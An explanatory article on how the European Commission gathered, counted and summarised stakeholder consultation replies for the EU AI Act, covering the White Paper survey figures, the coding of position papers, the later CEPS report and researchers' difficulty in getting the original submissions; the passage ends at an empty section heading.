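# European Commission consultation summary reports on the EU AI Act

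## What the reports are and where they fit in EU law-making

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a small number of uses, imposes binding requirements on uses that could endanger people's safety or rights, and places few or no duties on most other systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council (the body in which national governments sit) adopted it in 2024. Before and after proposing the Act, the Commission asked companies, associations, researchers, public authorities and private citizens for their views, and it published reports summarising the replies. Few readers will consult the replies, which run to more than a thousand questionnaires in all the EU's languages, so what readers learn about them depends largely on how officials counted, grouped and condensed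 them.

### How the Commission prepares a law

In almost every field, only the Commission can propose an EU law, so the months before a proposal are a good time to influence it. Parliament and the Council can later amend or reject the proposal. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Commission to consult the parties concerned, and the Commission has turned this duty into internal staff instructions called Better Regulation. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission published a Better Regulation agenda in 2015 with guidelines and a toolbox, and completed a major update in 2017. The guidelines set out the requirements, while the toolbox gives practical advice that binds staff only where the Commission has expressly made it binding.

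The 2017 version of the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* applied while officials prepared the AI Act. Under these guidelines, the responsible commissioners first had to approve the start of work. Officials then published an inception impact assessment, which briefly outlined the problem, the options and their likely effects, and gave the public four weeks to comment. They also had to hold an online public consultation of at least twelve weeks, and could add targeted consultations, such as workshops or interviews with invited groups. Next, they prepared the impact assessment, a staff document that compares the policy options, and sent a draft to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that reviews the quality of such assessments. The department in charge needed a positive opinion from the Board before the commissioners could decide whether to adopt a proposal. After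 adoption, the public had another eight weeks to comment on the proposal.

The Commission distinguishes consultation from feedback. In a consultation, it asks specific questions, and minimum standards apply. These require clear documents, a chance for all relevant parties to take part, enough time to do so, and publication of the results. Feedback means general comments on an existing document, such as an inception impact assessment, and the minimum standards do not cover it.

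### The factual summary report and the synopsis report

A factual summary report is published soon after a consultation closes, as a separate document on the consultation's web page. It covers only that consultation and records who replied and what they answered, without drawing policy conclusions. In guidelines from 2017, the European Commission advised staff to state who had contributed, whom they represented, which aspects they addressed, what views and concerns they had, and which channels they had used. Staff were to avoid commenting on the input or taking a position, and to add a disclaimer that the contributions did not represent the Commission's official view. The Commission described all this as "good practice", but did not make the report compulsory or set a deadline for it.

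The synopsis report was compulsory. Officials write it at the end of the process, and it covers every consultation activity for the initiative, including feedback on the inception impact assessment. They annex it to the impact assessment if there is one. They can also publish it separately, as they did with the European Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), the synopsis report for a plan on consumer policy.

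Besides describing the responses, a synopsis report should show respondents how far the Commission took their input into account and why it did not take up certain suggestions. Officials write the factual summary before they have, at least formally, settled on a proposal. By the time they finish the synopsis report, they have a proposal to explain, so readers can reasonably expect some justification mixed in with the description.

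Both reports draw on closed questions and position papers. Officials can count the answers to closed questions because respondents choose from fixed options. Position papers set out respondents' views in their own words, so officials have to read and sort them, which takes far more judgement. For both, officials usually divide respondents into stakeholder groups such as business, citizens, academia, civil society and public authorities.

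### What the 2020 rules required of the analysis

People and organisations choose whether to reply to a public consultation, so a sector with well-staffed associations may send many replies while a group with little time or money sends few. The European Commission told its staff in 2017 that replies are generally not statistically representative and that "ratios can generate a false perception of representativeness". Officials who needed representative figures were to use another method, such as Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey.

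The guidelines gave less detail on coordinated campaigns, in which an organisation suggests answers to its supporters. They required officials to assess the relevance of the opinions thoroughly where campaigns were large or response rates low, but gave no threshold for identifying a campaign or method for reporting one.

The consultation chapter of the 2017 guidelines has no numerical rule for how much weight each reply or stakeholder group gets. It suggests arranging the analysis by stakeholder group when many groups hold conflicting views on a few issues, or by topic when there are many issues and less conflict. Organisations that tried to influence EU decisions without signing the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists, generally went into a separate category. Officials were also to assess how the policy affects respondents, whether they speak for themselves or for others,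 and how an association arrived at its common reply. An official might reasonably give more weight to an association with hundreds of members than to a single firm, and the chapter neither forbids this nor explains how to record it.

### The 2021 revision

The Commission replaced these guidelines on 3 November 2021, more than six months after it proposed the AI Act. Even the communication announcing the change, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)219* (2021), dates from 29 April 2021, eight days after the proposal. It would therefore be unfair to judge the 2020 reports by the newer guidelines, although the comparison is useful.

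Under the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), officials must publish a factual summary within eight weeks of the end of a public consultation, though the deadline is only indicative when there are many replies. They must record all views, including dissenting ones. A "call for evidence" replaces the inception impact assessment, and the synopsis report remains an annex to the impact assessment. The Commission says the guidelines are internal instructions and create no legal commitment towards outsiders, so a respondent who thinks a report misrepresents a submission can complain but probably cannot enforce the guidelines.

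The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) contains most of the detail. A factual summary may be up to five pages long and should give the number of participants, their countries and stakeholder types, and any campaigns or discarded replies. Its disclaimer is broader than in 2017 and must now include a warning that the replies are not a representative sample of the EU population. A synopsis report may be up to ten or fifteen pages long. Besides the results of each consultation activity, it should explain how officials processed the data, whether they reached all the groups they had identified, where the results of different activities contradict each other and, where relevant, why the Commission did not follow a widely supported view.

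The toolbox also advises officials to give the number of replies behind every percentage ("150 out of 200") and generally to avoid percentages when the total is below 100. An overall figure is of limited help unless officials break it down by group. In the toolbox's invented example, 74% of industry respondents think a law delivers benefits but only 32% of citizens agree, a difference that a single average would hide.

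As a rule of thumb, ten or more replies that are identical across all the closed questions now count as a campaign, unless coincidence is more likely. Coincidence would be more likely if, for example, ten very different people gave matching replies to a short questionnaire that received 10,000 answers. Officials should remove campaign replies from the main analysis, examine them separately, and report how many people supported the campaign and what they wanted.

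Weighting has a narrower meaning in the toolbox than the one above, namely the statistical technique of making some answers count for more or less so that the total resembles the population. The European Commission advises against it for public consultations because officials would need to know the make-up of both the population and the respondents, and they rarely do. If they use it anyway, they should disclose it. However, the same chapter recommends a "stakeholder credibility test", in which officials ask how long an organisation has existed, how well it knows the subject, whom it represents, how useful its past contributions were and how seriously others take it. They then consider the outcome in their analysis, which they could hardly do without giving some replies more influence than others. The toolbox has no formula for this informal weighting, so the advice against statistical weighting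 largely does not apply to it.

On 28 April 2026, the European Commission presented a plan to reform these rules again (Saravakos 2026, *Speed Over Substance*). It intends to gradually add the new measures to the guidelines and the toolbox. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, described the revision as ongoing in October 2026. The report objected that the revision would let a single commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation and would not require targeted consultations to be balanced.

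### From the White Paper to the Act

Work on the AI Act began before any of the reports. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) dates the start to 2018, when the Commission set up a group of 52 experts to advise it on AI. The group drafted ethics guidelines, revised them in response to more than 500 submissions, and published them in April 2019. Over 350 organisations then tested a checklist that turned the guidelines into practical questions.

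A White Paper sets out options for EU action before a legal text exists. The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020 and opened a consultation on it the same day. The consultation page describes two sets of proposals in the paper. The "excellence" proposals were measures to support research, cooperation between member states and investment. The "trust" proposals were options for future legal requirements, mainly for high-risk AI, meaning uses dangerous enough to safety or rights to need binding rules. A separate report on safety and liability accompanied the White Paper.

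The questionnaire had three corresponding parts, which the results page for the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists as actions to support the development and uptake of AI, options for a regulatory framework, and safety and liability. The second part bears most directly on the later Act. It asked about remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people from a distance by their faces or bodies, for instance with cameras in a public square. It also asked about conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements, which either the provider or an outside body can carry out.

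The consultation was open for almost seventeen weeks, well over the twelve-week minimum. The table shows what followed and which report belongs to which step.

| Date | Step | Report on the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2020 | The White Paper consultation closes | See the next row |
| 17 July 2020 | The Commission publishes first results | Factual summary report |
| 23 July 2020 | The Commission publishes the inception impact assessment, which draws more than 130 comments | Synopsis report (April 2021) |
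| November 2020 | The Commission completes its fuller analysis of the White Paper consultation | Final consultation report |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with the impact assessment | Synopsis report, as Annex 2 of the impact assessment |
| April to August 2021 | The public comments on the proposal | Comments online; the guidelines required no factual summary |
| June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the Act, which enters into force on 1 August | None |
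| November and December 2024 | The Commission consults on guidelines about the definition of an AI system and the prohibited uses | Report by the think tank CEPS (2025) |

The first results came out 33 days after the consultation closed, sooner than the later eight-week rule would have required. The results page on the Commission's website is still dated 17 July 2020, which can mislead because the page links to the final report from November.

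That final report falls between a factual summary and a synopsis report. Like a factual summary, it covers a single consultation, but it analyses the responses much more fully, including the position papers. It leaves out the workshops and the comments on the inception impact assessment, which a synopsis report has to cover. The synopsis report on the AI Act is in Annex 2 of the impact assessment. The Commission also commissioned a supporting study for the impact assessment from CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone.

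The public consultation on the AI Act also came unusually early, because the Commission launched it with the White Paper. In the standard sequence of 2017, the inception impact assessment comes first and outlines the consultation to follow. The guidelines allowed the different order because a Commission paper that opens a consultation needs a twelve-week consultation of its own, and officials need not hold another at every later step. Respondents in the spring of 2020 were therefore reacting to the White Paper's ideas, before the Commission had published an outline of the options for a legal act. The Commission eventually compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, the same requirements with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and mandatory requirements for all AI.

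The Commission continued to consult on how to apply the Act after it was adopted. A consultation in late 2024 covered what counts as an AI system and which uses the Act prohibits. Another, in June and July 2025, covered how to classify high-risk AI. Respondents commented mostly on the meaning of particular words and on examples, as the Commission was no longer asking whether to legislate.

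## Who answered in 2020 and how the answers were counted

The factual summary report of July 2020 consists mostly of numbers. Officials counted 1,215 replies to the White Paper questionnaire and divided them into six groups. The European Commission also put the contributions online, which has allowed some outsiders to recount them.

| Stakeholder group | Replies | Share of all replies | Share if citizens are left out |
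|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33.4% | – |
| Business | 352 | 29.0% | 43.5% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13.2% | 19.8% |
| Academia | 152 | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Other | 72 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Many accounts put the total at over 1,250 instead. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an industry association that took part, explains that the higher figure includes position papers sent without a questionnaire. There must have been more than 35 of these. Their senders answered no closed questions, so the percentages below exclude them. The percentages also exclude what respondents wrote in their own words, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues analysed separately in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

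### What respondents chose

Nearly every action in the first part of the questionnaire, on promoting AI, received high approval. According to AENEAS, 90% of respondents rated action on skills as important or very important, 88% said the same of support for research and 87% of coordination with member states. Even a special focus on small and medium-sized firms got 69%. Approval was easy to give because people rated each action separately and did not have to choose between them.

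The part on regulation listed six concerns. AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways that nobody can explain, make it harder for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate. Respondents rated each concern from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Breaches of fundamental rights were important or very important to 90%, and discrimination to 87%. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a short notice in the legal journal eucrim, writes that the 90% "fear" such violations, which is a little stronger than what the questionnaire asked. A company can consider privacy an important concern and still believe that its own product handles it well.

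Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI* reports that 42% of respondents supported a new regulatory framework, while 33% thought existing laws needed changes to close gaps. Only 3% found current law sufficient, and the remaining 22% or so gave some other answer or none. It would be accurate to report either that three quarters of respondents wanted the law to change or that fewer than half wanted a new law.

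Respondents were more divided on whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI. Overall, 42.5% agreed that they should and 30.6% doubted it. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed. Those who doubted it may have had different reasons, such as wanting rules for all AI or finding a division into two classes too crude.

For remote biometric identification in public spaces, the answers were as follows:

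| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never allow it | 28.1% |
| Do not allow it until there are specific EU guidelines or legislation | 29.2% |
| Allow it only in certain cases and under conditions | 15% |
| Add requirements beyond those for other high-risk AI | 4.5% |
| No further rules needed | 6.2% |
| No opinion | 17% |

In its impact assessment, the European Commission says that 76.7% wanted regulation "in one way or another". That figure is the sum of the first four rows, allowing for rounding, so it combines people who wanted a ban with people who would accept the cameras under conditions. It shows that few respondents were content with the existing rules, but not which new rules they preferred. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark argued in their submissions that important public security reasons might justify such systems under strict legal conditions. A head count gives a national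 government's response the same weight as a single citizen's, although the government will later vote on the law in the Council.

Respondents also chose among ways of enforcing the rules for high-risk AI. The most popular, with 62%, was a combination of checks before and after a system goes on the market. Conformity assessment by an outside body before sale received 28%, self-assessment by the provider 21%, and checks only after sale 3%. These total 114%, so some respondents evidently chose more than one option. The combined option did not specify who should do the check before sale, which matters to small companies that would have to pay an outside assessor.

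For AI outside the high-risk class, the White Paper suggested a voluntary label for companies that met the requirements anyway. About half of respondents (50.5%) found this useful or very useful, and 34% did not. On liability, Wahl reports that 60.7% favoured revising the Product Liability Directive, the EU law on compensation for damage from defective products, to cover risks from certain AI applications. Fewer (47%) wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI.

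### Percentages of whom?

The White Paper proposed a two-part test for high-risk AI. An application would qualify if it was in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also likely to create such risks. The factual summary reports that 59% backed this definition. However, only 449 of the 1,215 participants answered the question, so about 265 backed it, or 22% of all participants.

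Saying that only 22% agreed with the definition would be just as misleading, because it implies that the other 78% rejected it. Of those who took part, 766 did not answer the question, perhaps because they had no view on a fairly technical test or had grown tired of the questionnaire. Readers needed a figure such as "about 265 out of 449, with 1,215 taking part", which is roughly the form that the Commission's toolbox now recommends.

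The denominators are harder to work out in the European Commission's impact assessment, which breaks down some of the same answers by group. It reports that 89% of all respondents considered discrimination an important or very important concern, two points above the July figure. The share was 78% among EU citizens, 76% among small and medium-sized firms, 91% among academic institutions, 90% among civil society and 89% among large businesses. EU citizens made up 35% of the sample, small and medium-sized firms 7% and academic institutions 14%, according to the same document. For the total to reach 89%, more than 99% of the remaining respondents would have had to be concerned, but they include civil society and large businesses, which were at about 90%.

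The overall figure and the group figures must therefore have different denominators. Officials probably excluded people who skipped the question or had no opinion from the overall figure but included them in the group figures. Surprisingly, citizens appear less concerned than large businesses about safety (73% against 83%), discrimination (78% against 89%) and fundamental rights (83% against 87%). Perhaps they were, but they may also have skipped more questions, which would lower their percentages if skipped answers were counted. There were also only about 70 to 200 large businesses, since one firm made up a rounded 1% of the group.

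### What if business had counted for more, or for less?

Business respondents were keener than others to limit new rules to high-risk AI, so the overall 42.5% depends partly on how many of them replied. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the effect, if one assumes that business and non-business respondents answered this question at the same rate. Business then supplied 352 of the 1,215 answers and everyone else 863, and support outside business was

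(0.425 × 1,215 − 0.546 × 352) ÷ 863 ≈ 37.6%.

Leaving business out would have lowered the result by about five points. Weighting business and non-business respondents equally would have raised it to about 46%, the midpoint between 54.6% for business and 37.6% for non-business.

The assumption is probably not quite right, since companies with a direct interest in the rules may have skipped fewer questions, but the error makes little difference to the result. If 90% of business respondents and only 70% of the others answered, support outside business would be about 36%, and the equally weighted figure about 45%.

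On the original assumption, support for limiting the rules to high-risk AI would reach half only if business carried about 73% of the total weight. Weighting could move the figure by several points, but it could hardly have produced a majority. The calculation applies only to this question, and repeating it for others would require the business figures for those too.

### A recount of the organisations

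Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used the same replies to study what organisations wanted from AI regulation. They started with 1,216 contributions, one more than in the factual summary. They removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505 organisations. The Commission had counted 406 citizens, so most of them were presumably among the unidentified 460. The business share rose to 39.8% because the study left out citizens.

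They then calculated two scores for each organisation. Its concern score is the average of its ratings, from 1 to 5, for the six concerns listed above. Its stringency score is the average of its ratings, on the same scale, for the importance of six possible mandatory requirements. These covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. The table gives the averages that their statistical model predicts for each group.

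| Group | Organisations in the sample | Concern | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academia | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other (including trade unions and public authorities) | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business respondents were less concerned about AI than every other group and less keen on strict rules. Their stringency score was still above 4, so the typical business respondent considered these mandatory requirements important. Among the concerns, the gap between business and academic institutions was smallest on whether AI might endanger safety (0.24 points) and largest on whether AI might act in ways that nobody can explain (0.60). Among the requirements, the gap was largest on human oversight (0.55).

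The stringency score may not measure a wish for strict law. The questionnaire asked how important each mandatory requirement "of a possible future regulatory framework" was. A company that preferred no new law could still answer that clear liability rules would be very important if there had to be one. Tallberg and colleagues treat a 5 as a strong preference for including the requirement in the Act, which probably makes some reluctant respondents look like supporters. Comparisons between groups are less affected, since all of them answered the same questions.

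The type of organisation also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in either score in the model, less than the table may suggest, so organisations of the same type often disagreed with one another. Technology companies and their associations, for instance, scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, though the evidence for this difference is weak. They did not differ clearly from other businesses on stringency. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, grouped the 2020 submissions by the beliefs they expressed, and the resulting camps cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. A summary of only what "business" or "civil society" thinks will miss much of this disagreement.

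Tallberg and colleagues also expected a wider gap between business and other organisations in countries with strong commercial AI sectors, because companies there have more to gain from a single European market, while NGOs and others have already experienced the technology's problems. They measured a sector's strength using the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which covers such things as the number of AI companies per head and start-up funding.

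They estimate that the gap in concern grows from about 0.3 points where the sector is weakest to about 0.9 where it is strongest. The gap in stringency grows by a similar amount, from about 0.2 to 0.8. The article presents both results as support for the theory, but only the result for concern is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the result for stringency should be treated as suggestive at most.

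### Did business dominate?

Business sent 29% of the replies in 2020, fewer than citizens did, and the estimate above suggests that it shifted the answer on high-risk AI by about five points. These figures don't support the common criticism that business dominates EU consultations. In a later consultation on applying the Act, however, industry made up over 47% of respondents and ordinary citizens under 6%, according to CEPS (2025).

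The charge looks stronger when only organisations are counted. Business sent more than twice as many replies as civil society, and a trade association that speaks for hundreds of companies still counts as one reply. Counting replies also doesn't measure their quality. Lake cites research by Dür (2008) and Bunea (2013) which found that EU consultations are formally open to all but favour those with money, staff and technical expertise. Lake adds that these advantages don't guarantee success, because even a well-argued demand has to fit the EU's legal principles and what authorities can administer.

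Some businesses thought the questionnaire was slanted against them. Thales, a large French aerospace company, complained that "the emphasis seems to be put more on concerns than on opportunities". This was a fair criticism, because respondents rated six things that could go wrong with AI, while the part on promoting AI asked which measures governments should take. Neither part required them to weigh benefits against risks, so the 90% who considered breaches of fundamental rights an important concern may include many people who expect AI to do far more good than harm. But the slant cannot explain why NGOs scored higher than businesses, because both rated the same list.

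Studies of other EU consultations differ on how biased participation is. Tallberg and colleagues cite Quittkat and Kotzian (2011), Bunea (2017) and Binderkrantz and colleagues (2020) as evidence that the Commission has reduced bias. They also cite Rasmussen and Carroll (2014) and Røed and Hansen (2018), who found that participation leans towards business, especially on technical subjects that attract little public attention. AI regulation is technical but was also a prominent topic in 2020, so it is hard to tell what these studies imply for that year's consultation.

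Tallberg and colleagues see no serious imbalance among their 505 organisations, except perhaps the large number based in Belgium, where many groups keep an office close to the EU institutions. Their results hold without the Belgian groups, but they are cautious about generalising beyond the organisations that took part, because nobody has a list of everyone with a stake in AI regulation to compare the respondents with.

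## How written submissions were sorted into arguments

In 2020, respondents wrote 6,667 answers to the questionnaire's 18 open questions, and more than 400 respondents attached a position paper. Before these texts could be counted, someone had to decide what each one argued. The Commission gave this job to Renda and colleagues, who carried out the supporting study and analysed the open answers and the position papers separately.

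A spreadsheet ranks the most prominent arguments on each open question and breaks them down by stakeholder group. It also contains the full text of the answers, so readers can check whether respondents made the arguments credited to them. Each open question drew about 370 answers on average, from roughly three in ten participants.

### From 462 files to 408 papers

Some 422 respondents uploaded 462 PDF files, and the Commission forwarded 13 more position papers in the week before the team's deadline. The team discarded duplicates, flyers, copies of the questionnaire and academic articles unrelated to the White Paper. It summarised papers that arrived after the deadline but left them out of its totals, which cover the remaining 408 papers.

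Analysts gave each paper one row in a second spreadsheet. They answered multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether its overall view of the White Paper was broadly positive, broadly negative or unclear. They also extracted up to three main arguments, without a list of topics to choose from, and summarised the paper in at most four sentences.

The team also checked every paper for its position on four preset topics: the definition of AI, the costs of regulation, the institutions that would oversee AI, and the requirements for high-risk AI. Open extraction can find subjects the team had not thought of, but someone must later decide which differently worded arguments are the same. Preset topics make papers easier to compare but miss anything not on the list.

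Renda and colleagues left the preset topics out of their ranking of main arguments because they covered them separately. Their finding that the definition of high-risk AI was the most important point for many respondents therefore doesn't take those topics into account. At least 74 papers made the definition a main argument, while about 188 mentioned the requirements for high-risk AI, a preset topic. A mention is weaker than a main argument, so it is unclear whether the requirements would have ranked first if they had been included.

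### Who did the coding

According to the annex on methods, "a group of analysts" did the coding. The annex does not state how many analysts there were or describe any check on whether two of them would code the same paper the same way. The usual check is to have two people code a sample independently and compare the results.

Such a check would have been useful because some of the choices were debatable. Seven papers argued that no new requirements were needed, and the analysts put them under "other" opinions rather than with the papers that broadly disagreed with the White Paper's requirements. The analysts may have had good reasons, since a company can approve of a requirement and believe that existing law already imposes it. Counting the seven papers as disagreeing would have raised disagreement from 12% to about 14%.

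A percentage of agreement alone would not have been enough, either. The analysts marked 84% of papers as not addressing costs. Two people who marked papers at random in that proportion would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of them. Researchers therefore often report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

In the team's favour, the second spreadsheet contains the data and a short summary for each paper, so outsiders can recode a sample themselves.

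### Why the figures are minimums

Renda and colleagues ask readers to treat all their numbers as minimums, because an analyst could record only three main arguments per submission, however long it was. If a company's fourth argument was that the definition of high-risk AI was unclear, the company is not among the 74 counted as making that argument.

The analysts counted only seven papers as making human oversight a main argument, but found it mentioned in 109 when they looked for it among the requirements. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the ranking excluded the preset topics. A low count in the ranking is therefore poor evidence that few respondents cared about a topic. Likewise, 42 papers (10%) stressed fundamental rights, although 90% of questionnaire respondents considered breaches of them an important concern. The questionnaire included that concern, while respondents chose their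 own subjects in position papers.

On the preset topics, the analysts recorded only explicit positions, so the number of silent papers is a maximum.

| Preset topic | Papers that did not mention it | Papers that did |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of regulation | up to 344 (84%) | at least 64 |
| Institutions to oversee AI | up to 314 (77%) | at least 94 |
| Definition of AI | up to 286 (70%) | at least 122 |
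| Requirements for high-risk AI | 54% | about 188 |

A respondent that did not mention a subject may still have had a view on it. An NGO that did not mention costs, for example, may have thought them worth paying, or may have left the subject to companies.

Counting papers that don't mention a topic also distorts comparisons between groups. Business looks keener than NGOs on the White Paper's requirements, probably mostly because more business papers discussed them. At least 31% of business papers broadly agreed with the requirements, against 21% of NGO papers, but only 38% of NGO papers mentioned them, so about 55% of those that did were in favour. Among business papers, 73% of those from associations and 59% of those from large companies took a position, and smaller firms did so less often. Agreement among the business papers that raised the subject was therefore probably around half.

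### What each group argued

Respondents from every stakeholder group criticised the definition of high-risk AI, but for different reasons. Many respondents found a division into high and low risk too simple, and at least six papers recommended the five risk levels that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed. Some respondents thought the definition too broad and others too narrow, so the 74 papers show dissatisfaction with the definition but no overall preference for stricter or looser rules.

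The White Paper did not explicitly define AI, so the analysts compared the submissions with the definition from the Commission's expert group. That definition covers systems based on machine learning or symbolic rules but does not explicitly include simpler automated decision-making.

| Group | Definition too broad | Definition too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 24 | 5 |
| Academia | 1 | 6 |
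| NGOs | 4 | 8 |
| All papers, including other groups | 37 | 27 |

Respondents who found the Commission's definition of AI too broad feared over-regulation and legal uncertainty, and 11 of them wanted it to cover only machine learning. Of the 27 who found it too narrow, 15 wanted to add automated decision-making. Renda and colleagues count both groups together as 64 papers that disagreed with the Commission, though no single change could have satisfied both.

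They also write that a majority of academic respondents considered the definition too narrow, but this is true only among those who took a position. The reported percentages imply about 49 academic papers in total, so six papers are about one in eight.

The voluntary label for AI outside the high-risk class had less support in the papers than in the questionnaire, where about half of respondents found it useful. Of the 52 papers that discussed it, at least 21 were sceptical and eight were in favour. Critics expected extra costs, doubted that a label would work or thought it would confuse consumers. The sceptics included at least 11 business associations and three small or medium-sized firms. Most of the large companies that mentioned the label tended to favour it, perhaps because they could more easily afford it.

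Business was more united on liability. At least seven business associations and large companies thought the existing rules were probably sufficient, a view almost nobody else shared. Consumer representatives wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a victim would no longer have to show the company was at fault.

Most mentions of costs also came from business (42 of 75). The US Chamber of Commerce, for instance, warned that small firms would avoid high-risk fields or launch their products outside the EU if they first had to pass a conformity assessment. The 75 mentions come from about 64 papers, because some raised both the general cost of compliance and the paperwork.

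On institutions, 24 papers wanted an EU agency for AI, 15 wanted a less formal committee or board, and 14 opposed any new body. Renda and colleagues say that a majority of those who discussed the issue supported a new EU body. At 39 out of 94 (41%), the supporters were the largest group but not a majority.

Elsewhere in the study, the team lists objections without counting them. On training data, some respondents pointed out that a company may need personal data to prevent discrimination, while EU data protection law requires it to collect as little as possible. A ranking by frequency could easily put this conflict near the bottom, though it would be just as real if only one respondent had noticed it.

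### How many wanted to ban biometric identification?

At least 93 position papers discussed remote biometric identification. Of these, 19 called for a ban in public spaces, seven called for a moratorium and 19 described it as acceptable under strict conditions. The rest took other positions or none that the analysts could classify.

The 19 papers can produce very different percentages:

| Compared with | Papers | Share for a ban |
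|---|---|---|
| All position papers | 408 | 4.7% |
| Papers that mentioned the subject | 93 | 20% |
| Papers that wanted a ban, a moratorium or conditions | 45 | 42% |

The 4.7% figure is a poor measure of support because its denominator includes more than 300 papers that never mentioned the subject. The 20% figure is easier to compare with the 28% support for a ban in the questionnaire, whose respondents included people who had read the question and had no opinion.

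The remaining difference probably has much to do with who wrote the papers. Only one of the 34 business papers that mentioned the subject supported a ban. Of the other 59, 18 did (31%), slightly above the questionnaire result. Almost half of the papers in favour came from NGOs.

Support for a moratorium fell much further. It was slightly more popular than a ban in the questionnaire, but only seven papers proposed one, four of them from research institutions. People may readily choose a moratorium when a form offers it but rarely think to propose one themselves.

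### The 2025 report on definitions and prohibited uses

CEPS also analysed the consultation on the definition of an AI system and the prohibited uses, which closed in December 2024. Its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) covers 88 questions, combining the distribution of answers with a description of respondents' comments. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports nearly 400 replies in *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025). CEPS's percentages imply about 383, so the 5.74% who replied as citizens would be 22 people.

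The 47.2% from industry consists of industry organisations (20.9%), providers of AI systems (15.1%) and organisations that use them (11.2%). IDPC calls this a majority, but it is slightly less than half. CEPS warns that because so few citizens took part, the replies may give an incomplete picture of what matters to the people AI affects most.

The warning is frank, but CEPS does not apply it consistently in its executive summary, which reports "strong consensus" that clearer guidelines were needed to separate legitimate from prohibited uses. It gives no numbers or breakdown by group. A company that wants to know what it may sell and a rights group that wants to close loopholes can both ask for clarity but disagree about where the line should go. The 2021 study's "at least 24 business papers" was more informative, despite its limits. The concern that the definition of AI might cover ordinary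 software had persisted since 2020.

The Commission issued the guidelines in February 2025, before it released the report meant to inform them. MLex's *Stakeholder inputs on AI Act's bans, AI definition released by EU Commission* (2025) dates the report's release to 13 May. IDPC writes that the Commission drew on the consultations when drafting the guidelines. Officials probably had CEPS's findings, or at least the replies, well before May, because the published report still urges them to prioritise writing guidelines. Outsiders had no summary to check the guidelines against when they appeared. The eight-week deadline in the Commission's rules would have expired in early February, but it applies to public consultations, and this one was targeted.

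### Access to the original replies

Readers who doubt the July 2020 summary can check it against the replies themselves. The summary linked to all the contributions and position papers, according to Wahl, and the European Commission still offers them for download.

Researchers had to file requests under the EU's law on access to documents to obtain submissions to the late 2024 consultation. In *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, Lanamäki (2025) asked in April for those from industry organisations and academia. The Commission extended its deadline to 2 June, and the request succeeded. Heikkonen (2025), in a document of the same title, asked for those from civil society and "other entities". The Commission replied with a list of documents and how much of each it would disclose. The four categories requested made up about 59% of respondents.

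According to CEPS, 85% of respondents agreed to the publication of at least their organisation's details, and the other 15% marked the question as not applicable. Respondents' wish for privacy therefore does not explain why researchers had to ask.

Access was harder still for the 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The consultation received 427 submissions, according to the AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the Commission has published a report on them, it is hard to find.

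In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale requested the whole set in January 2025 and later narrowed the request to 15 documents. When the Commission sent them, Veale objected that it had left out files attached to the questionnaires, which often contained the entire substance of the reply. In December 2025, the Commission wrote that it would miss its deadline for answering a follow-up case. In *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, Gorwa also first asked for everything, then settled for 22 documents from AI providers and received files in two batches.

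The Commission consulted twice on how to classify high-risk AI. It used replies to the first consultation, held in June and July 2025, and workshops that December to prepare draft guidelines, but a report on those replies is also hard to find. In May 2026 it opened a second consultation, on the draft. The questionnaire for this consultation appears in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the completed reply from BSA, a software industry association. Respondents pick a section of the draft, and for many comments they enter a paragraph number and explain the problem in at most 500 characters.

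With this form, respondents do much of the sorting that analysts did in 2020. That should make the coding more consistent, though an objection to the whole approach does not fit easily under a paragraph number. Sending a separate position paper would not help, because the Commission announced that only replies through the online questionnaire would count towards its "final summary report", according to Connected Automated Driving's *Feedback sought on EC guidelines for high-risk AI systems classification*. That rule would have excluded the position papers that some organisations sent without a questionnaire in 2020.

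## How the summaries were used in the impact assessment, and the criticism

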